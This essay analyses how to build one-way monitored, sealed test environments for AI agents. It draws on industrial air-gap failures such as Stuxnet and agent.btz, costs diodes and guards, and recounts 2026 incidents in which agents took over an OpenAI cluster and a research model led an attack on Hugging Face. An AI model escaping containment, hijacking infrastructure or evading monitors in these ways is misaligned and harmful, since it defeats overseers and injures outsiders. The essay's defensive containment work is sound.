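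The sample wasn't random, because companies volunteered for the assessments, 75 of them in the previous year, and the department also sent teams to companies that had already had an intrusion. The volunteers may have had worse security than other companies, or they may have taken it more seriously. The companies ranged from a firm with seven employees to some of the largest in the country, and McGurk didn't give separate figures for power plants or any other industry.

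An average can also hide a great deal when the extreme is 250. If one company in a group of 25 had 250 connections and the other 24 had one each, the average would be

*(250 + 24 × 1) / 25 ≈ 11*

McGurk didn't give a median, which would have shown how many direct connections a typical company had. He also didn't define "direct connection", so some of the 11 may have been known links behind a well-managed firewall. The figure is 15 years old and isn't a reliable guide to today's plants.

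The more useful finding is that none of the hundreds of assessments found a separate network. Even with a biased sample, this is strong evidence that separation was rare among the companies the department visited. An evaluator who believes that a sandbox has no outside connection should want more proof than a network diagram.

### Drives that people carried in

In 2008, someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and malware spread through unclassified and classified systems. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), citing an article by Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn, describes the incident as the most significant breach of US military computers up to then. Lynn said of the period before the breach, "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated" (reproduced by CHDS, a US centre for homeland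 security education).

*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes the malware, agent.btz, as a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk category. The military still took nearly 14 months to remove it, partly because nobody had a reliable inventory of the network. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were set up, and after more than a month he still had no answer.

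In 2010 it was still unclear whether agent.btz had sent any data out. The secret and top-secret networks had so little connection to the internet that an intruder might never have learned that the malware had reached them. The isolation may well have protected the secrets even though it didn't prevent the infection. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some of the people who worked on the clean-up doubted that.

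According to CHDS, someone had used the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rule allows this, and so would a diode pointing into the classified network. Such a diode would not have stopped the worm by itself, but unlike the drive, it would not have carried data back out. Agent.btz copied itself from drives to computers and back, and a drive that staff use on both networks is a slow two-way connection.

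The military banned removable drives from November 2008 to February 2010. It also sped up the installation of security software on individual computers, made security training and patches mandatory, and created Cyber Command, which coordinates the defence of its networks.

Stuxnet is the best-known malware to reach an isolated plant. The control systems at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium, had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond therefore reasoned that Stuxnet would have needed a removable drive to get there, and that employees may have carried it in unknowingly (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010). *Stuxnet Malware Mitigation (Update B)*, an advisory to plant operators from the US agency CISA, also identifies USB drives as a main route, although Stuxnet could spread across networks too.

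Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation. Iran's centrifuges broke at rates of up to 10% a year anyway, and no outsider had verified that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet targeted. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. CBS News reported that the damage forced a brief shutdown, but Albright and colleagues point out that Iran gave no reason for the halt.

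Stuxnet also sent the plant's computers false signals, so operators thought the centrifuges were working normally. International inspectors could gauge the damage by counting the broken centrifuges that workers carried out of the building. A one-way copy of the plant's data sent to head office would have contained the same false readings. This is another reason to keep some of the sensors in an agent test out of the agent's reach.

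Drives can carry data out of an isolated network as well. ProjectSauron, malware that went unnoticed for about five years until researchers discovered it in 2016, used USB devices to take data from isolated computers. Researchers have also shown that isolated computers can leak data through physical signals such as sound, heat and radio waves.

### Harmful content with a valid signature

If a drive or a supplier's line is an approved route, security depends on what staff check before they let something through. Stuxnet would have passed some common checks. Part of it carried a valid digital signature, and after the certificate behind that signature became unusable, a second version appeared, signed with a different certificate. Stuxnet also used four software flaws that had no patch at first, so a plant that had installed every update would still have been vulnerable.

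A signature shows which key signed a file, but an attacker may have that key. Staff who bring packages and tasks into a sealed test environment should therefore treat a valid signature as one requirement among several. A waiting period for new packages also helps, though Stuxnet shows that the wait might have to be long.

NCSC lists infected laptops and vulnerable software updates as other ways malware can enter a plant. Maintenance staff need laptops and software updates, so a ban on flash drives doesn't close these routes. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents likewise used a package service that the company had approved, but the harmful requests came from inside.

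The three older cases show what can happen on an approved route with weak checks. None of them involved a guard that inspected the malware and let it pass, so they can't be used to estimate how often a good guard would fail.

### Flaws in the barrier itself

Public cases of attackers breaking through the software of a one-way gateway or a guard are hard to find. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, points out that firewalls have a much longer public record of flaws, misconfigurations and backdoors. Scott calls data diodes inherently immune to all three because they are so simple.

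This is a fair description of optical hardware with no software, but a complete gateway also has a computer on each side. Scott's own list of weaknesses includes the Linux servers that most commercial gateways rely on. Attackers may be able to exploit these servers if nobody keeps them up to date, and often only the vendor has the skills to maintain them. A flaw in one of them could let an intruder falsify or block the data, or attack the network on that server's side, even though it wouldn't reverse the light in the fibre.

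NCSC warns that devices at the edge of a network are particularly exposed when they have known flaws. It tells operators to update these devices routinely and replace them before manufacturer support ends. It also advises against using obsolete products for any security control, even if they still work. A diode's optical part may last for decades, so an evaluator could easily keep an old gateway long after its software becomes unsafe.

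During routine maintenance at a plant, staff may turn off some monitoring rules to avoid false alarms, and an attacker can use that period to hide. In an agent test, someone has to confirm that every rule is back on before the next agent starts.

### Has anyone reversed a data diode?

People often say there has never been a reported case of someone reversing a data diode. The claim appears in a table of strengths and weaknesses in Scott's paper, which the security training institute SANS published in June 2015. The table lists "No reported cases" of anyone bypassing diodes or exploiting them to enable two-way traffic. Scott doesn't cite a source or describe a search. Later reference articles have repeated the claim almost word for word without giving its date.

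The same table suggests why there were no reports. Diodes weren't common or well understood in 2015, so attackers had few to work on. Industrial gateways were also hard for attackers to obtain and study, an advantage Scott calls "security through obscurity". An agent that has read a vendor's manuals, or an intruder who buys a second-hand gateway, would reduce that advantage.

A little arithmetic shows how much is missing. Suppose that users have run diodes for a total of *n* device-years and that none has ever been reversed. With 95% confidence, the yearly rate of reversals is then at most about 3/*n*. But if victims would notice and publish only a fraction *q* of the cases, the lack of reports supports a weaker limit of

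*3/(qn)*

With a hypothetical 10,000 device-years and full reporting, the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 10,000 per year. If only one case in ten became public, the limit would be 3 in 1,000. Neither the number of device-years (*n*) nor the fraction of cases reported (*q*) appears to be public, so the lack of reports can't be used to set a useful limit.

The statement is probably still true of well-made hardware diodes. Their construction and the certification tests on products such as the Dutch diode are better evidence for it.

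An attacker can thoroughly compromise a network even if its diode works perfectly and no data passes through it the wrong way. Scott describes the simplest case, in which the diode points into a plant and an attacker outside sends malware through it. The attacker gets no reply and can't learn whether the attack worked, but malware like Stuxnet can be designed to do its damage without further instructions. A diode pointing out of the plant prevents attacks through that link, but malware can still arrive on a drive, a laptop or a forgotten line.

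### What secrecy leaves out

The US Defense Department kept the 2008 breach classified until Lynn wrote about it in 2010, although a journalist had reported the worm earlier. The NRC first publicly acknowledged the Davis-Besse infection seven months after it happened, once SecurityFocus had published the story.

At the 2011 hearing, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that some companies prefer to conceal their losses and others may not know that they have been attacked. Official counts can also miss the most important case. In September 2010, Siemens, which made the control equipment Stuxnet attacked, knew of 15 infections worldwide and reported no harm to any plant's automation. Siemens had stopped selling its controllers to Iran, so this count probably didn't include Natanz.

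The public record probably has more gaps for diodes and guards than for ordinary firewalls, because the main users of diodes and guards are militaries, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants. A government that found a way through a guard would have good reason to fix it quietly. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to the kinds of failure that occur, but not to how often each occurs.

### Checks that these cases support

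The first remedy at Davis-Besse was a list of every outside connection, and an evaluator should have such a list before the first run. It needs to be based on an inspection of the equipment, because diagrams leave things out. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link at a network's edge that doesn't appear on any drawing, and warns that a supplier's product may contain undocumented devices. Surveyors should follow the cables, look for wireless equipment and remote-management ports, and ask each supplier how it gets access for maintenance. They can then compare what they found with the diagram.

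Every connection on the list should have a purpose and a named person responsible for it. The people running the tests also need to see the list. At Davis-Besse, the IT staff had dealt with the NRC's order, but the engineers never heard about it.

Someone who didn't build the environment should repeat the survey. Suppose that an inspector has a 95% chance of finding any particular connection and that there are 11 of them. The chance of finding all 11 is

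*0.95¹¹ ≈ 57%*

If a second inspector searches independently, each connection has a 0.25% chance of escaping both, and the chance of finding all 11 rises to about 97%. The improvement is smaller if both inspectors start from the same faulty diagram, because they will tend to miss the same connection. When a developer hires an outside evaluator, each may also assume that the other has checked. In Anthropic's tests, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection.

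Removable drives need rules that staff can follow for years. The Pentagon's complete ban lasted 15 months, and a sealed test environment that takes in weights and packages on drives can't impose one. It can block ordinary drives on every machine except one transfer station, and use only drives that the evaluator has bought and numbered for this purpose. The same rules should apply to laptops that repair staff bring, which are easier to overlook.

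A survey becomes outdated as soon as someone changes a cable or a setting, so evaluators also have to test the boundary repeatedly. NCSC recommends searching all of an organisation's public internet addresses for exposed systems, including any that suppliers operate for it. This search would find a machine that outsiders can reach, but it might have missed the fault in Anthropic's tests, where the open connection led outward. It therefore can't replace the automatic check from inside the sandbox before each run.

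Tests before a run can't detect a connection that appears during it. NCSC recommends continuously monitoring traffic between network segments to confirm that the segmentation still works. In a sealed test, software can compare the records from a separate switch with the list of permitted connections and stop the run if it finds an unlisted one. The harmless test events that check the feed can also test this alarm, if they occur when the staff on duty don't expect them and someone records how long the staff take to react.

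## What one-way monitoring costs

In a sealed test environment, the diode will probably cost less than the skilled staff time needed to survey cables, test the boundary before every run and rehearse alarms. Evaluators also pay for approval and upkeep, and they give up some research that needs a connected network or runs much faster on one. Nobody appears to have published a total price for such an environment. The best evidence comes from public contracts, estimates for nuclear plants, and what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about their pauses in 2026.

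### What the price of a diode includes

Story and den Besten built a diode for about $70, but they report that some commercial products cost more than $100,000. Their sources for commercial prices date from 2012 to 2023. The reseller CDW-G's page *Forcepoint Data Diode Security Appliance* lists one model at $82,293.74, although CDW-G's parent company, CDW, discontinued it in May 2025.

Cheaper products exist. Owl Cyber Defense's *7 Myths About Data Diodes* calls it a myth that diodes cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Owl sells diodes, and the Forcepoint price shows that at least one model did cost that much. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of US Defense Department research programmes, sponsored a project to demonstrate a low-cost diode from Fend. The British government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2022), lists a contract of about a year for a "Defence Data Diode" at £39,600.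 It is a service contract, so the price may cover support rather than a device.

The $70 did not cover the computers at each end or the time to set them up. A commercial gateway usually comes with vendor support and software that can copy a database or a log server. Buyers may have to keep paying for that support. In March 2026, the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams and power plants, renewed software support for its Owl diodes for a year, according to Govly's *Award for OWL Cyber Defense Data Diode Software Support Renewal* (2026).

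A higher price can also buy certification and speed. Certification matters most when a government client requires it. Speed matters less, because text and tool results from 1,000 agents would use only a small part of the laboratory diode's capacity. Buyers can't tell whether they are paying for better reliability, because vendors don't publish reliability figures. Commercial products don't work with one another, so a buyer who wants to change vendors may have to replace both ends of the link.

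A home-built diode is a cheap way to find out whether a one-way feed suits a test. Most evaluators would probably want a stronger barrier to return traffic than electrical tape over the receiver's transmitter when testing a dangerous model.

### Labour at nuclear plants

NRC's *Regulatory Analysis of Final Power Reactor Security Requirements* estimates that the agency's cybersecurity rule for nuclear plants would have a one-time cost of $1.175 million per site, plus $19,200 to write a cybersecurity plan. The $1.175 million includes $375,000 for equipment and installation, $600,000 for managers and computer staff to assess the plant and set up the programme, and $200,000 for training. Each site would then spend $275,000 a year, of which $75,000 is for maintaining the equipment and $200,000 is for giving 2,000 people an hour of training each.

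Leaving out the plan, ten years would cost

*$1,175,000 + 10 × $275,000 = $3,925,000*

Equipment and its maintenance make up $1,125,000 of this, or 29%. Training makes up $2.2 million, or 56%, and other labour the remaining 15%.

These are forecasts for a rule issued in 2009, and they cover a plant's whole cybersecurity programme, not just its diodes. An evaluator would also have far fewer people to train than a nuclear plant, so the set-up costs are a better guide. The NRC expected set-up labour to cost more than equipment, even excluding training.

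The industry expected much higher costs when the NRC drafted a similar rule for facilities that process nuclear fuel. Ashkeboussi (2016), in *Fuel Cycle Facility Cyber Security Implementation Costs*, a letter on behalf of NEI, put the average at about $1.8 million per facility, while NRC staff had estimated $273,000. NEI had a reason to estimate high because its members would have had to pay, but some of its objections are convincing. The staff's draft assumed that forming a cybersecurity team would cost nothing, whereas NEI expected many facilities to hire people. The draft also left out costs after the first year. NEI added $100,000 for testing and $300,000 for software, and raised the hardware estimate from $120,000 to $600,000.

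Part of the disagreement was about how many devices staff would have to examine. Ashkeboussi expected some facilities to screen up to 13,000 devices to find at most 800 that needed protection. Pietrangelo (2014), in *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54*, had complained that the rule for power plants made operators protect hundreds to thousands of devices, most with no direct link to sabotage. The NRC rejected that petition in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems* (2021). It agreed that some devices may not need protection, but wanted each plant to work out which ones. An evaluator can avoid much of this work by building a small enclosure from a few kinds of machine instead of sealing off part of an existing research network.

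### Approving a guard and keeping it current

A guard can cost much more than a diode. Adam advises US defence programmes to buy an existing cross-domain solution if they can, because building a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Modifying an existing product is usually cheaper than building one, but the changes have to go through a certified laboratory. The defence approval process also includes on-site tests, routine patches and a new accreditation every year.

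In one British contract, a buyer agreed to pay £1,910,450 for a year of a system that lets users import and export data between a less secret and a more secret network (Contracts Finder, 2024). The description doesn't give the number of users or sites, so an evaluator can't scale the price to a test environment. The system had to follow NCSC's import and export patterns, which NCSC has since begun to replace, so the buyer may also have to pay to change the design.

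A private evaluator that stays off government networks wouldn't need the Pentagon's approval, which would save time, but it would have to find its own experts to test the guard. Evaluators may be able to reduce costs by sharing facilities. US officials are pushing agencies to move from local guards to specialist service providers, partly to reduce long-term costs. A government institute could similarly run one enclosure for several evaluators if it kept each developer's weights separate.

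The developers of an agent test harness can also rename or add fields in any release. A guard that blocks unknown formats will then reject the records, and observers will lose part of the feed until somebody updates the rules. US testing of guards covers their rule sets as well as their software, so even a small rule change can mean another test. Military systems with fixed message formats largely avoid this problem.

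Suppose a harness changes its log format once a month and staff need a week to write, test and approve each new rule for the guard. Evaluators would spend almost a quarter of the year with an incomplete feed or an outdated harness. They can avoid most of this delay by putting a small converter inside the enclosure that turns the harness's logs into a fixed format with a few fields. The guard's rules then stay the same and only the converter changes. Staff still have to test the converter on sample logs from each new release, because one that silently drops a field would mislead the observers. Evaluators can also keep one version of the harness for a whole series of tests and do without the features of later releases.

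### People on site

Because remote observers can't log in through a diode, somebody on site has to restart crashed programs, answer questions and stop the run if necessary. A year has 8,760 hours, so filling one such post day and night takes more than four full-time people. At the $100 an hour that the NRC assumed for plant staff, it would cost

*8,760 × $100 = $876,000*

a year, as much as ten of the Forcepoint appliances. Engineers who understand both AI agents and isolated networks probably cost more than $100 an hour today. A two-week test needs only 336 hours, or $33,600 at the same rate, so evaluators who run occasional tests can spend far less than those who keep an enclosure running all year.

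Automated monitoring reduces the need for people but uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Evaluators should budget for this whether or not they use a diode. In a sealed enclosure, though, any monitor that has to block actions needs its own hardware inside.

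### Research that slows down or stops

OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face attack shows how much ordinary research depends on network connections. The company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, but then had to check each workload separately. On August 18, about a month after the company discovered its part in the attack, a significant number of workloads still had to be moved to the new environment. Isolation also delayed the safety and alignment work it is meant to support, although OpenAI moved that work first.

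Preloading causes a smaller delay each time evaluators add a task. Staff have to find and check every package the task needs, then run the task inside the enclosure. If the agent then fails because a tool is missing, they may have to repeat the test.

Putting the model inside the enclosure ties up expensive servers. On a shared cluster, other work can use the servers between tests, but in a sealed enclosure they may stand idle. If the enclosure is busy for a fraction *u* of the time and a server costs *c* per hour, each useful hour costs

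*c/u*

At 25% use, an hour of testing costs four times as much as on a server that is always busy.

Debugging also takes longer. Suppose a researcher needs six attempts to fix a fault in a task. On a connected machine, each attempt might take ten minutes, so the repair takes an hour. If every new version waits half a day for checks and a second person's signature, the repair takes three days. Evaluators can save much of this time by developing tasks in an identical environment outside, with a harmless model, and bringing them in only once they work.

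Some tests can't be moved into an isolated environment. For example, a stored copy of a few websites can't fully replace the live internet access that AISI gave its agents. Anthropic still allows for such tests. For unreleased models, it works with the outside evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

### What weak isolation cost in 2026

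Evaluators should compare these drawbacks with the consequences of failed isolation. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, it was already accepting slower research in exchange for stricter controls. It later paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

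OpenAI would probably have strengthened its controls even without the attack, because it had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have critical hacking abilities. Other losses came directly from the incident. OpenAI rebuilt the cluster that agents had taken over, along with its database and storage. It also stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, and of the models derived from it.

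Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some still needed manual review at the end of August.

The roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic redirected to security, reliability and privacy should be counted separately, because that effort began in April, before the July incidents. It used 12.5 engineer-years for every month that all of them took part. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer. All of this went toward securing the whole company, and agent tests are only a part of that. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, but mainly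 to stop models from learning to cheat, so better isolation would not have avoided that delay.

Neither company has put a dollar figure on its pauses. The comparison an evaluator has to make is still simple to write down. If stronger isolation costs an extra *C* per year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by *Δp*, and an incident costs *L*, the isolation pays for itself when

*C < Δp × L*

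If one-way monitoring hypothetically cost an extra $1 million and cut the chance of an incident by ten percentage points, an incident would have to cost more than $10 million to justify it. That loss, *L*, should include harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, even if the evaluator never has to pay for it. The NRC couldn't put a number on the benefits of its security rule either. Its *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis* puts the average cost of the whole rule at $1.78 million per site and $594,600 a year, but justifies the rule with a description of its benefits.

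The pauses also suggest that isolation is cheaper to build early. OpenAI had to pay for the stronger environment anyway, and its researchers lost time waiting for it.

### Three levels of isolation

The table compares the kinds of cost at three levels of isolation. Too few figures are public to estimate a price for any level.

| | Enforced network rules | Diode with a simple log format | Full guarded enclosure |
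|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Separate firewall and network sensors | The same, plus a diode, an isolated monitoring network and, in layout B, dedicated model servers | The same, plus a guard and filters |
| Approval and upkeep | Check the rules before every run | Also maintain the software at both ends | Also test every rule change and keep the guard patched |
| Staff | Can mostly work remotely | Someone on site during runs | On-site operators, guard specialists and people to review releases |
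| Research lost | Live downloads | Also remote debugging and quick changes | Also easy sharing of transcripts |
| Tests that could justify it | Most routine tests, and outside evaluations without access to the weights | A developer's cyber tests of its most capable models | Tests with state secrets or highly dangerous results that people on other networks must follow |

Enforced rules are the minimum for any test that should have no internet access. A separate firewall that blocked everything except the model's API would probably have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's tests. It needs no diode and costs little compared with weeks of paused research.

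Software rules are less convincing against a model that can find unknown flaws. OpenAI now requires its strictest safeguards for all work with Astra and for other cyber tests. Tests like these are the best candidates for a diode, but the diode is worth its cost only in layout B, where the model runs inside the enclosure. The log format can stay simple because the whole feed goes to an isolated network, where cleared researchers read it. An evaluator at this level doesn't need a guard for the feed itself.

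A full guarded enclosure makes sense when people on a less protected network need a continuous supply of material from the test. If an auditor needs to read the transcripts only a few times, it is much cheaper to fly the auditor to the test site and provide a desk there. Adam likewise tells defence programmes that, before buying a cross-domain solution, they should consider changing the system so that it no longer needs one.

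Tests that need the live internet can't run in a sealed enclosure, so the evaluator's money is better spent on a short list of permitted sites and a monitor that can block actions before they run. If evaluators can't make those controls reliable for a particular model, they should leave the test out and accept that they will know less about what the model can do.
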